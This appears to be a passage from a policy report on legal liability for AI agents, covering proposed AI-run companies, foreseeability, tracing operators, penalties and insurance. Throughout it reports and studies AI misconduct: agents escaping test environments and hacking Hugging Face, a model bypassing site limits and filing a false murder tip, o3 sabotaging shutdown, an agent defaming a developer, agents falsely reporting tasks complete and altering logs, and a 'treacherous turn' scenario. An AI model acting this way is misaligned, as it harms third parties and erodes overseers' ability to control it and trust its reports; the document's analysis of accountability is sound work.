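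Time pressure, which Alice's agent also faced, had a stronger effect than any of this. When an employee mentioned a deadline, no model followed the neutrally worded rule with the small fine in more than 9% of runs.

The results are useful, but the fine would have fallen on Penny's company, so they show how agents treat a penalty on their principal. That is not quite the kind of penalty A-corps involve. The percentages are also rough, because each comes from at most 25 runs.

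*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a market experiment that comes closer to an A-corp. In each round, two AI-run firms decided how much to make of each of two products. The firms could compete in both markets or quietly divide them, so that each had one product almost to itself and could sell it at a higher price. One group of firms had no rules against dividing the markets, and a second had a written ban. In the third, a program monitored the firms' output and could warn them, suspend them or take between 35% and 100% of a round's profits.

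Each condition had 90 runs. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average level of collusion was 3.1 without rules, 3.0 with the ban and 1.8 with enforcement. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the runs without rules and 5.6% of the runs with enforcement. This is the best evidence here that AI agents respond when the firm they run loses money for misconduct.

The result may not hold in messier settings. The firms' output was public, so the risk of being caught, one part of the deterrence calculation, was high. The program also looked for much the same market patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion, so the firms may have learned to avoid those patterns without learning to compete. Finally, the firms received advice on how to regain good standing along with the fines, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from the fines alone.

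Enforcement can sometimes work without changing the offender's mind. In *Restitution Over Deterrence*, AI agents share a fishery, and one greedy outsider can empty it within two or three rounds. Social pressure does not stop this. A majority vote to return the outsider's catch directly to the water restores the fish whether or not the outsider learns anything, and it improves results by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3.

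The failure of social pressure matters for proposals to let agents police one another. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a scheme in which agents report a breach and trading partners restrict the offender until it makes amends. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows whether other agents' disapproval changes how an agent later behaves.

There is even less evidence on monitoring. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) describes an experiment in which some agents were told that researchers were recording and evaluating them, and others that nobody was watching. But the paper studies the register of the agents' language, and an agent can speak more carefully without behaving better. None of these experiments involved agents that had their own savings and faced the threat of losing them months later, which is roughly the situation an A-corp would create.

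### Ships, rivers and agents without owners

An A-corp needs a human owner, but some agents may not have one. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, a paper from Google DeepMind, suggests treating such an agent somewhat like a ship. A ship can cause enormous damage while its owner hides behind foreign companies, so maritime law lets a court "arrest" the ship itself. If the owner does not come forward to settle the claim, the court can sell the ship and pay the victims without anyone having to believe that the ship is conscious.

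They think of personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can separate, just as a landowner can give someone the right to use a field but not to sell it. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, mainly to recognise what people owe the river, which the local Māori regard as an ancestor. An ownerless AI might need almost the opposite arrangement, in which it has a duty to pay for harm and a court could seize its funds or core software, but it has no right to vote or to stay switched on.

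A captured ship is in only one place, but an AI may have copies in several countries, so seizing one copy might achieve very little. The proposal therefore depends on giving each agent a fixed legal "address", through registration or a cryptographic identity, and the agents that most need one are the least likely to have it. Compensation is a more realistic aim than deterrence, because a court that can find an agent's money can use it to compensate victims even if the agent is indifferent to losing it.

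### Building the law into the agent

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who cares about the law only because breaking it may have consequences for him. A-corps are an attempt to control agents like this. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) prefer agents with "a strong motivation to obey the law". Such an agent would refuse to break into Z's servers even if it were certain it would not be caught.

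O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to place duties directly on AI agents and to require developers to design agents that fulfil them, at least where the stakes are high. They are particularly worried that governments could replace human officials, who may refuse illegal orders, with what they call "AI henchmen". Legal immunity often protects the state and its employees from being sued, so the threat of liability does little to deter such orders, and the agent itself has to refuse them.

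Older proposals of this sort required programmers to translate laws into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because models can read statutes and court decisions, and could consult a lawyer about hard cases.

An AI agent that can read the law may still break it. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a chief executive orders an AI agent to help cover up fraud and violence. Amazon's Nova 2 obeyed the order in all ten runs and DeepSeek v3.2 in nine, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 always refused. Aithos puts agents in simulated jobs where they have to break European law to reach their goals. Average compliance with the law ranged from 7% to 54% across 12 models.

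Telling agents to obey does not solve the problem either. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* reports that the best model complied 70% of the time and that no open-weight model (one that anyone can download) complied more than 39% of the time. All these tests put agents under pressure to break the law, so failure rates would be lower in ordinary work. Still, the large differences between models suggest that some developers could do much better.

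Deterrence and law-following can also conflict. Okamoto and colleagues found that some models followed a rule until they learned the penalty for breaking it. An agent trained to weigh every fine against every gain might respond well to A-corps, but it would no longer treat the law as binding.

Perfect obedience to the law also has dangers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) describes scholars' discussion of the risks of automated compliance and "perfect enforcement". People sometimes break minor laws for good reasons, as when someone speeds to get an injured child to hospital. An agent could also obey every law of an unjust government without having goals that people would morally endorse.

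### Could people hide behind an A-corp?

Critics of AI personhood worry about *responsibility laundering*, or arranging for a machine or a company to take the blame in place of the people behind it. Catholic World News reported that on 30 October 2026 Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility. Air Canada tried to shift blame to its chatbot in a similar way, and the tribunal might have found the argument harder to reject if the airline had been able to put the chatbot in an A-corp.

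If an A-corp with $10,000 does $1 million of damage, its owner loses at most $10,000 and the victims bear nearly all the loss. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already make owners pay more if they gave a company far too little money, mixed its money with their own or used it for fraud. An owner who ordered the harm, or who was negligent in creating the AI, would get no protection. If these rules proved too weak, Arbel and colleagues would consider unlimited liability.

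This is a reasonable answer, but it leaves victims to prove in court that one of the exceptions applies. It would be simpler to require every A-corp to carry insurance in proportion to the damage it could do. Insurance would not fully address the Pope's concern, because a company can pay for harm without any human explaining it. Victims could at least use the public register to find out whom to ask, and a legislature could require the owner to reply.

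### Agents that outgrow the penalty

An agent may behave well only while it has to. In the deterrence calculation, an agent with a 30% chance of being caught refrains because it expects to lose more than it would gain by acting, but its goals have not changed. If it later becomes powerful enough to reduce that chance below 25%, it will act. AI safety researchers call such a change a "treacherous turn", and an A-corp might hasten it by helping the agent become rich.

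Arbel and colleagues reply that such an agent would look for resources anyway, and that it had better collect them where a court can see and confiscate them. They add that an agent that can make progress lawfully has less to gain from rebelling, and that other A-corps, which depend on trade and stable laws, would have a reason to help stop a rebellion. The first two points seem right for agents that courts can still control. The third assumes that the other A-corps would not do better by joining the rebellion, but OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face in large numbers.

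Even law-abiding A-corps could end up owning much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits from automation might otherwise go to a handful of AI companies. A government could tax A-corps and give the money to people who had lost their jobs. Voters could keep A-corps out of critical industries, or let them grow only if they had a good record. But these remedies require governments to remain willing and able to restrain A-corps that have become rich, and ordinary companies have often used their wealth to influence the governments that regulate them.

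Property may also give an agent a reason to resist being switched off. Some models already resist shutdown in tests. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again.

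Arbel and colleagues hope that the AIs in an A-corp will come to care more about the A-corp than about any one copy. An operator could then switch off a faulty copy without much resistance, because the A-corp would keep its money and go on pursuing its goals. A copy that escaped onto the internet would have no money to buy computing power, which would make escape less attractive. They admit that individual copies might still care about their own survival.

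Closing the A-corp is the most severe penalty a court could impose, but it deters the AIs only if they would lose something that matters to their goals. In that case, they also have a reason to prevent the closure, by hiring good lawyers or moving the money before the court can act.

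## Can an agent's harmful action be foreseen, and traced to someone?

A court can fine a company or close an A-corp only if it knows which one was behind the agent. The people behind an agent usually deserve blame only if they could have foreseen the harm. Those who disagree about responsibility gaps often make different assumptions about whether agents can be traced and whether their harms can be foreseen, and the incidents of 2026 provide some evidence about who is right.

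### Foreseeing an act and foreseeing its kind

Nobody could have predicted that about 700 AI agents would attack Hugging Face on 11 July 2026, but it was much easier to predict that agents would some day get out of a test environment and do damage elsewhere. Whether the attack was foreseeable depends on which of these predictions counts.

| View | What someone has to be able to foresee |
|---|---|
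| Matthias's argument for a gap | What the machine will do in the particular case |
| Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem | The outcome, with a probability at least as high as the person's share of responsibility |
| Negligence law | The type of harm, but not how it comes about |
| Baum and colleagues on answerability | Enough to take precautions against harms of that general sort |
| Nyholm on the owner of a randomising device | That the device is dangerous |
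| Strict liability in its purest form | Nothing |

Hardly anyone could meet the first two standards, since people use agents to avoid choosing every step. These standards would also excuse people who should be held responsible, such as a drunk driver, who can't predict whom he will hit. But "something might go wrong" is too vague to be much use as a standard, because it is true of every agent and gives nobody a reason to do anything in particular.

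A sensible middle position is that a prediction counts if it is specific enough for someone to know which precaution to take. "Agents with impossible tasks will look for a way out of the test environment" meets this standard, because a developer can respond by strengthening the environment and watching the agents. The developer doesn't need to know which company the agents will reach, since the precautions are the same for every company.

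### What developers knew, and when

Almost everything looks foreseeable after an accident. To avoid judging by hindsight, we need to know what had happened before the accident and who knew about it at the time.

METR, two of whose staff investigated the Hugging Face attack, keeps a public list of earlier cases called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It describes 44 cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. METR found 18 while testing what models can do, 24 come from public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from the reports Anthropic publishes with its new models, which probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how badly its models behave.

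In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent went beyond its task and also deceived someone to some degree. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. METR excluded tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It chose the cases it found most interesting from a larger pool, which included more than 100 instances of cheating in its own tests alone, so the list can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave. It does show what kinds of misbehaviour a developer should prepare for.

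The list's date makes it useful evidence against OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had documented all 44 cases by May 2026, including escapes from test environments and attempts by agents to hide what they had done. METR published them in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given it access to their internal agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the study's main conclusion, that such agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. METR thought they were still far from able to sustain one against a determined effort to shut it down. OpenAI had therefore taken part in a study that warned of something close to the July attack about two months before it happened.

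California claims that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times. This proves less about July, though it sounds more damaging, because an agent can be out of control without attacking anyone. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI had made only 27 of these incidents public when the state sued. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the claimed total is higher than the number outside researchers have found.

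Only incidents that came before the attack, such as the alleged access to Australian government websites in June, can show that OpenAI should have expected it. An episode on 20 September came too late for that, but it suggests that OpenAI was slow to respond even to a problem it could foresee. After the company had tightened its security, an agent allegedly got out of its environment during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI could hardly have been surprised by then, and it noticed within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

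A developer can also have evidence of a harmful action without knowing it. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during a hacking test that was supposed to be a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company learned of this only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the relevant ones. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found no other cases as serious as the four it already knew about.

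Four cases in 481 million is about one in 120 million, though most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to break into anything. Even a very low rate produces incidents when a company runs agents on this scale. Anthropic could not have acted on an incident it had not noticed, but if it should have checked its transcripts sooner, its ignorance is a poor excuse, like that of John, who pressed the button without reading the warning sign.

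### The false murder tip

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about the murder and had a tip form. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes that the page described no suspect. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample text and was not trying to deceive anyone. The police department's records show the tip as spam, and no homicide investigator received it.

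Anyone who lets an agent act on random web pages can foresee that it will fill in a form, even if nobody could have predicted a false murder tip. Anthropic had clearly considered what an agent might do on real websites, because its instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive. But they did not bar it from submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Blocking form submissions would have prevented the tip.

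An instruction alone might not have been enough. In another test, Anthropic told the same model to stop before the final submission, but the model submitted several forms because it expected one more confirmation page.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes these cases and several others, and judges their impact minimal. In one, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the university's server and used it to run the calculations there. In two others, Mythos 5 accessed public data that agencies charge for. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that the agent works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. The word also describes what OpenAI's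 agents did in July and what Alice's agent did at midnight. A developer that has named a pattern of behaviour and is changing its training to reduce it cannot plausibly call the next case unforeseeable.

Agents' misconduct therefore became foreseeable to different parties at different times. The four companies in METR's study had good reason by May 2026 to expect agents to bypass restrictions and escape test environments. A business like Company Y, which builds on another company's model, had good reason to expect this by late July, when OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Alice may still have no such reason, because she probably doesn't read incident reports and nothing she had seen would suggest that a booking assistant might hack a server.

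In 2025, a developer could reasonably have doubted that agents would commit blackmail or corporate espionage in ordinary use. Anthropic's experiments had already produced both that year, which could support an earlier date, but those were simulations that researchers had designed to tempt the models.

### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

A victim also has to find out whose agent caused the harm. In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun researched Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer who had rejected its code, and published a post accusing him of bias and "gatekeeping". Shambaugh did not know who ran the agent.

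The operator came forward anonymously six days later. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. Shambaugh's account in the AI Incident Database, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), adds that the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and that the operator switched between models from several companies, so no one company could see everything the agent did. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually told it to reply without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and did not explain why the agent kept running for six days afterwards.

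Outsiders can't check most of this, because the only record of the agent's activity is what it did on GitHub. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack on its own, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. The timing supports the first possibility, since the rejected code, the attack and a later apology all came within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the agent did its research faster than a person could have. But the operator had an obvious reason to play down their own part.

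Even if the agent acted alone, it is unclear where its combative manner came from. The agent followed a personality file that included a description of it as a "scientific programming God" and an instruction not to stand down. The operator may have written those lines, or the agent may have added some of them, since it could edit the file. The operator claimed not to know when some of the lines first appeared.

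Shambaugh therefore learned how the agent worked and what its operator said its purpose was, but he never learned the operator's name. The AI Incident Database's record, *SOUL.md*, lists both the operator and the underlying model as unidentified. Krook discusses a similar situation, in which the user is anonymous and nobody knows what they intended. Until someone identifies the operator and sees the instructions, nobody can tell whether the agent's action was unsanctioned or what the operator wanted.

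Whoever wrote the instructions in this case, it was fairly easy to foresee that an agent told never to back down, and to answer critics without asking first, might attack somebody. The difficulty is finding the person who should have foreseen it. The Hugging Face attack is almost the reverse, because everyone now knows the agents were OpenAI's and the argument is about what OpenAI should have expected.

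In both cases, and in that of the police tip, the victims learned what they knew about the agent's operator from the operator itself. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI got in touch. The Philadelphia police heard from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days after the tip and nine days after the company had found it, and called the delay "unacceptable". However, Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* (2026) reports that AI companies disclosed some incidents only after independent researchers had discovered them.

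### When someone else gives the orders

Identifying an agent's owner does not always reveal who gave the order. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Agents of Chaos* by setting up six agents and inviting 20 researchers to spend two weeks trying to make them misbehave. Each agent had an owner, its own virtual machine and long-term memory, and communicated mostly on the chat platform Discord. It could also run commands on its machine, handle email and change its own operating instructions. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

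Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and some were vulnerable to people who impersonated their owners. Agents disclosed sensitive information, took destructive actions on their own machines and passed unsafe practices on to one another. In one case, an agent that was trying to keep a secret disabled its own email program without properly checking that the secret had been deleted. Agents also reported tasks as complete when they were not, so an owner who relied on her agent's reports might not have known of a problem.

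The study was a search for weaknesses, so its 11 main cases don't show how common such failures are. The agents also resisted some attacks, for instance by refusing to help fake an email. They were less independent than their setup allowed, since they rarely used their scheduling tools to work without supervision and people started most of what they did.

That last finding makes tracing easier because there is usually a human instruction to find, but harder because the instruction may have come from a stranger. If a stranger tricks Alice's agent into leaking a file, tracing the agent leads to Alice, who did not give the order. She might still have to explain why her agent took orders from strangers.

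### Identifiers, registries and logs

Shapira and colleagues note that the US standards agency NIST has treated agents' identity and authorisation as priorities for new standards since February 2026. The usual proposal has three parts. An *identifier* is a credential, typically a secret digital key, that an agent uses to prove which agent it is. A *registry* records who is behind each identifier, much as the public register of A-corps would. A *log* records what the agent received and did. Together they could provide thin identity, the link between an AI's action and a human principal. All three are weaker when someone has copied an agent or runs an open-weight model on their own computers.

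| Tool | What it can show | What it misses with a copied agent or an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | That whoever acted held a certain key | Which copy acted, if several hold the same key, or anything at all about an agent with no key |
| Registry | Who registered the key | Who ran an unregistered copy |
| Model provider's log | What the model received and produced on the provider's computers | Everything, if the model runs on someone else's computers |
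| Operator's log | The instructions and the agent's use of tools | Whatever the operator or the agent has deleted or rewritten |
| Victim's log | What reached the victim's systems, and from which address | Who controlled the computer at that address |

Suppose an agent copies itself and its key from a registered user's laptop to a rented server. If the copy breaks into a hospital's computers, the registry will point to the user, who may not know that the copy exists. If the agent uses an open-weight model, someone could instead run the copy without a key. The model's developer would have no log to hand over, because anyone with enough hardware can run the model without contacting the developer again.

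Identifiers are most useful where an agent needs something from a party that can insist on seeing one. A bank can refuse to open an account for an agent without a key, but a hospital can't make an agent identify itself before attacking. Identifiers also help when the harm is accidental. If the police website had required agents to identify themselves, the department could have known within seconds that the murder tip came from a machine.

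### How far to trust the records

Agents altered some of the records of the July attack, though Wijk and colleagues found only small and obvious changes. METR had found no case among its 44 in which an agent effectively erased evidence or disabled monitoring. It concluded that routine checks could have caught all 44 cases, if anyone had carried them out. It would be unwise to assume this will remain true.

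A clean log is therefore weaker evidence than an incriminating one. A log that shows an agent planning an attack is still strong evidence that it did so, because an agent trying to pass a test has little reason to fabricate such a plan. If the log shows nothing wrong, a court should ask whether the agent could have changed it. The best safeguard is to store a copy where the agent cannot reach it.

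Records that someone else keeps are also valuable. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its own records, which lets outsiders check OpenAI's account. A victim without her own records would have to rely on those of the company she is accusing. A court could reduce this problem by counting missing or altered records against the party that should have protected them.

Someone also has to read the records, and Wijk and colleagues used AI agents for most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as some of the attackers. They produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One agent overlooked a large part of the data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

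The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The first analysis agent failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second thought the first might have exaggerated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol was lying to them, but doubt they would have noticed.

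They could not have read so much in six days without AI, and their main findings do not depend on any one transcript. But if a court case depends on what a particular agent wrote before a particular act, a person should read that passage and the text around it.

### What outside investigators can find out

In late July 2026, METR called for independent investigations into the causes of serious incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log all such incidents and let outside researchers lead or closely review the investigation of the worst ones. A full investigation might take months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. The investigation at OpenAI began the same week and fell well short of METR's proposal.

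| What METR wants investigators to be able to do | What they could do at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | Run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents |
| Read complete transcripts | Read about 1,300, most with small parts missing |
| Interview staff | Speak to nine researchers in some depth |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Nothing, because training was outside the agreed scope |
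| Retrain without parts of the data to find the cause | Nothing, for the same reason |

OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting the investigators back twice, when they had planned a single two-day visit, and for giving them a much larger set of transcripts after they found the first set incomplete. It told them that its own researchers could not use the research model either. But it could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. The investigators say that these restrictions hid nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that some of their editorial choices reflected a worry that other companies might stop inviting outsiders.

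The limits on the investigation's scope matter more than the deletions. Besides leaving out training, the investigators agreed not to examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. One would need to know these things to decide what OpenAI should have foreseen. The best independent account of the attack is therefore much more useful for understanding what the agents did than for judging the company.

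Reviews of a company's safety claims have similar limits. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from Anthropic's models was very low but not negligible, and the company published an independent review by METR alongside it. In October 2026 METR reviewed a later Anthropic report, which judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also formed a lower opinion of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples that the company had kept out of the public version, so people who read only that version would have had too favourable a view.

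### Evidence that would settle it

A dated list of OpenAI's 80 or more incidents, with the names of the people who knew about each, would be the best evidence of whether the July attack was foreseeable. If agents had repeatedly reached other organisations' systems before 7 July, and someone with the power to stop the tests knew it, OpenAI would have very little excuse. Its position would be much better if most of the incidents were minor or came later. The California Attorney General says the company has refused to provide detailed information about all of them, but a court could order it to. Attorneys general from other states have separately demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*.

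Before each large test of a future agent, developers could list the kinds of harm they expect and give the list to an outsider. Comparing these lists with what the agents then did would measure how well developers foresee harm, without hindsight bias.

Tracing would be easier to test. Researchers could have agents leave harmless marks on the systems of organisations that agreed to take part, then see how often investigators found the operator without the operator's help. They should test models on a provider's computers and open-weight models on private ones separately. If investigators could usually trace agents running on a provider's computers but not open-weight agents on private ones, it would be worth requiring identifiers and logs from providers, but victims of open-weight agents would need some other protection, such as a compensation fund.

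## Do penalties on companies make their agents better aligned?

Once someone has traced a harmful agent to a company, a court can make the company pay. Josh Hawley, one of the senators behind the AI Agent Accountability Act, expects the threat of liability to improve the agents. He predicted that companies facing it would "pay a little bit more attention to the development and training of these models", MeriTalk reports. DeBardeleben is more doubtful, because liability affects a model only through the choices of the people who deploy it.

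Hawley is right only if a company expects a penalty large enough to matter and responds by spending money on safety, not just on lawyers. The money has to go to something that affects the agent, such as better training, more testing or tighter limits on what the agent can access, and the agent has to behave better as a result.

Limiting an agent's access can prevent a great deal of harm. An agent with no route to the internet cannot break into Hugging Face, whatever its goals. But limiting access does not change those goals, so penalties that lead companies to limit access could make agents much less harmful without making them any better aligned.

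### What a precaution is worth to a company

Suppose a company's agents have a 4% chance each year of causing $50 million of harm. For $1 million a year, the company could cut that chance to 1%. Expected harm would fall by $1.5 million a year, from $2 million to $0.5 million, so the precaution is worth its cost.

The company, however, will compare the precaution's cost with what the company itself would save. If victims can trace only half of such harms, the precaution would save the company $0.75 million, which is less than it costs, so the company skips it. In this example, the precaution pays for itself only if victims can trace more than two-thirds of the harms.

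| Who pays for the harm | Yearly saving to the company | Does it spend the $1 million? |
|---|---|---|
| The company pays every time | $1.5 million | Yes |
| The company pays half the time, because victims trace only half of the harms | $0.75 million | No |
| The company pays half the time, but courts award double damages | $1.5 million | Yes |
| A customer has promised to pay, and has the money | $0 | No |
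| An insurer pays, and charges the same premium with or without the precaution | $0 | No |

The sum leaves out lost customers and bad publicity, which might lead the company to act anyway. It also assumes that victims sue. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a real case much like Alice's, in which an Australian asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. Few people would hire a lawyer over a missed fitness class, so harms like this may cost the developer nothing even when everyone knows whose agent it was.

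### Harms bigger than the company

Another problem is that penalties deter too little when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for. Suppose a company with $1 billion of assets has a 1% yearly chance of causing $10 billion of harm. Halving that chance would reduce expected harm by $50 million a year but save the company only $5 million, because it can't lose more than its assets. If the precaution costs $10 million a year, the company has no financial reason to take it. The company would save nothing by halving the size of the disaster, because a $5 billion bill would still bankrupt it. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes the same point about a company that has already caused enough harm to go bankrupt.

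Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, doubts that inability to pay for accidents is the main problem with the leading AI companies. He thinks that large companies such as Google and Microsoft could survive a $20 billion liability, though many start-ups could not. He guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. In his view, they are in a race that they believe will decide humanity's future, and a larger liability would not change that belief.

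Trout expects competition to deal with many everyday faults, because customers leave when a chatbot invents company policies. He is more worried about rare disasters that hurt people who are not customers. One of his examples, published seven months before the attack on Hugging Face, is a model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. OpenAI's choices in July fit this distinction rather well, since its commercial products had safeguards that it left out of the test.

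Whether a fine is trivial or serious also depends on how a court counts violations. At $2,500 per violation, OpenAI would owe California $200,000 for 80 violations, much less than the cost of the precaution in the first example. If a court instead counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack, the total would be $44 million. Both figures are illustrations, not predictions of what a court would count.

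The number of violations has already affected the penalty in a case against Meta. Grossman and Ramberg, in *Addictive software litigation*, report that a New Mexico jury found 37,500 violations in March 2026. At $5,000 per violation on each of two counts, the penalty came to $375 million. The number of violations can affect penalties less under S.B. 53, California's main AI safety law, because it limits financial penalties to $1 million per violation. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, contrast this limit with an earlier bill's focus on liability.

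### Paying for disasters that almost happened

The law professor Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, wants to change the law so that developers bear the whole risk they create. He starts by proposing strict liability. Negligence law requires only reasonable care, which in practice often means doing what other companies do. If nobody uses a promising new training method yet, a company that ignores it is probably not negligent. Under strict liability, the company would still have to pay for any harm its system caused, so it would have a reason to develop the method. The argument is especially strong for agents, because no established practice makes very capable ones reliably safe.

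Weil's other proposal deals with disasters too large for anyone to pay for. He would make developers pay *punitive* damages, on top of compensation, after a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial tricks and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court finds that using the system created a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so the developer pays each participant another $20 million in punitive damages.

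The attack on Hugging Face seems to be the kind of near miss Weil has in mind, because the agents did limited damage but might have done far more. It also shows how hard it would be to calculate the extra damages. In Weil's example, they would be $200 million if a jury put the risk at 0.02%, and $20 billion if it put the risk at 2%. Weil replies that regulators also have to estimate such risks, usually before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury can learn from how the system failed. But a jury that has just heard about a frightening failure may overestimate the danger.

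Even with a perfect estimate, Weil's sum may be too low. The developer pays the $2 billion only if there is a near miss and someone sues. If the chance of that is one in ten, the developer's expected bill is $200 million for a risk worth $2 billion. To raise the expected bill to $2 billion, the court would have to award $20 billion, which could bankrupt the developer. Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if near misses are rare. He also notes that American courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and dislike awards many times larger than the harm (these would be 200 times larger).

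*Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) warns against applying strict liability to every harm that AI causes. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, responds to Kevin Frazier, who fears that differing state rules would stifle innovation and disadvantage small developers. On innovation, Weil argues that strict liability discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can subsidise benefits the developer does not capture. This seems right in principle, but it depends on courts setting damages at roughly the right level.

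Krook suggests that researchers may already be trying to reach the safety standards that strict liability would encourage. If money is not holding them back, a larger penalty might achieve little. But OpenAI already had safeguards it could have used in July, so at least some precautions depend on a company's priorities rather than on new discoveries.

Courts may not adopt strict liability without a new law. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) would put AI in the same legal category as blasting with dynamite. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios that courts are unlikely to do this if they think AI is socially useful. He expects negligence law to improve testing anyway, as it did in computer security.

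### Insurance and the nuclear model

A company that could never pay for a disaster can still pay an insurance premium. If an insurer charged $1.5 million less to a company that took a $1 million precaution, the company would take it. Weil therefore proposes requiring developers to buy more insurance as their models become more dangerous. Under this proposal, a developer that could not find an insurer or raise enough money to cover the risk itself could not release its model.

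*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, the Institute for Law & AI's 2025 comments on California's draft AI policy report, warns that insurance probably won't work without liability. A company that doesn't have to pay for the harm it causes has little reason to insure against it.

The usual precedent for compulsory insurance is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which made American nuclear power companies buy insurance up to a limit and capped their liability at that limit. The public bears most of the risk above the cap. Keith (2026), in *Panel: AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies*, reports that experts discussed a similar scheme for AI at a Congressional Internet Caucus event in October.

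Weil opposes copying the cap on nuclear liability. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so they can control the part of the risk that the owner doesn't pay for. Nobody can write equivalent rules for very capable AI, so he wants developers to bear the risk of the worst disasters. Trout is less worried about a high cap because he thinks companies stop increasing their safety efforts once the possible bill is large enough.

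Trout would require only the few most advanced developers to buy insurance, with at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. No developer could use an insurer it owned alone, but developers could form a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its customers. A mutual would have a reason to pay for safety research that no single developer wants to fund for its rivals' benefit. Trout cites American Nuclear Insurers as evidence that specialist insurers can do this kind of work. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and bases premiums partly on the results. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though it did not fund his research.

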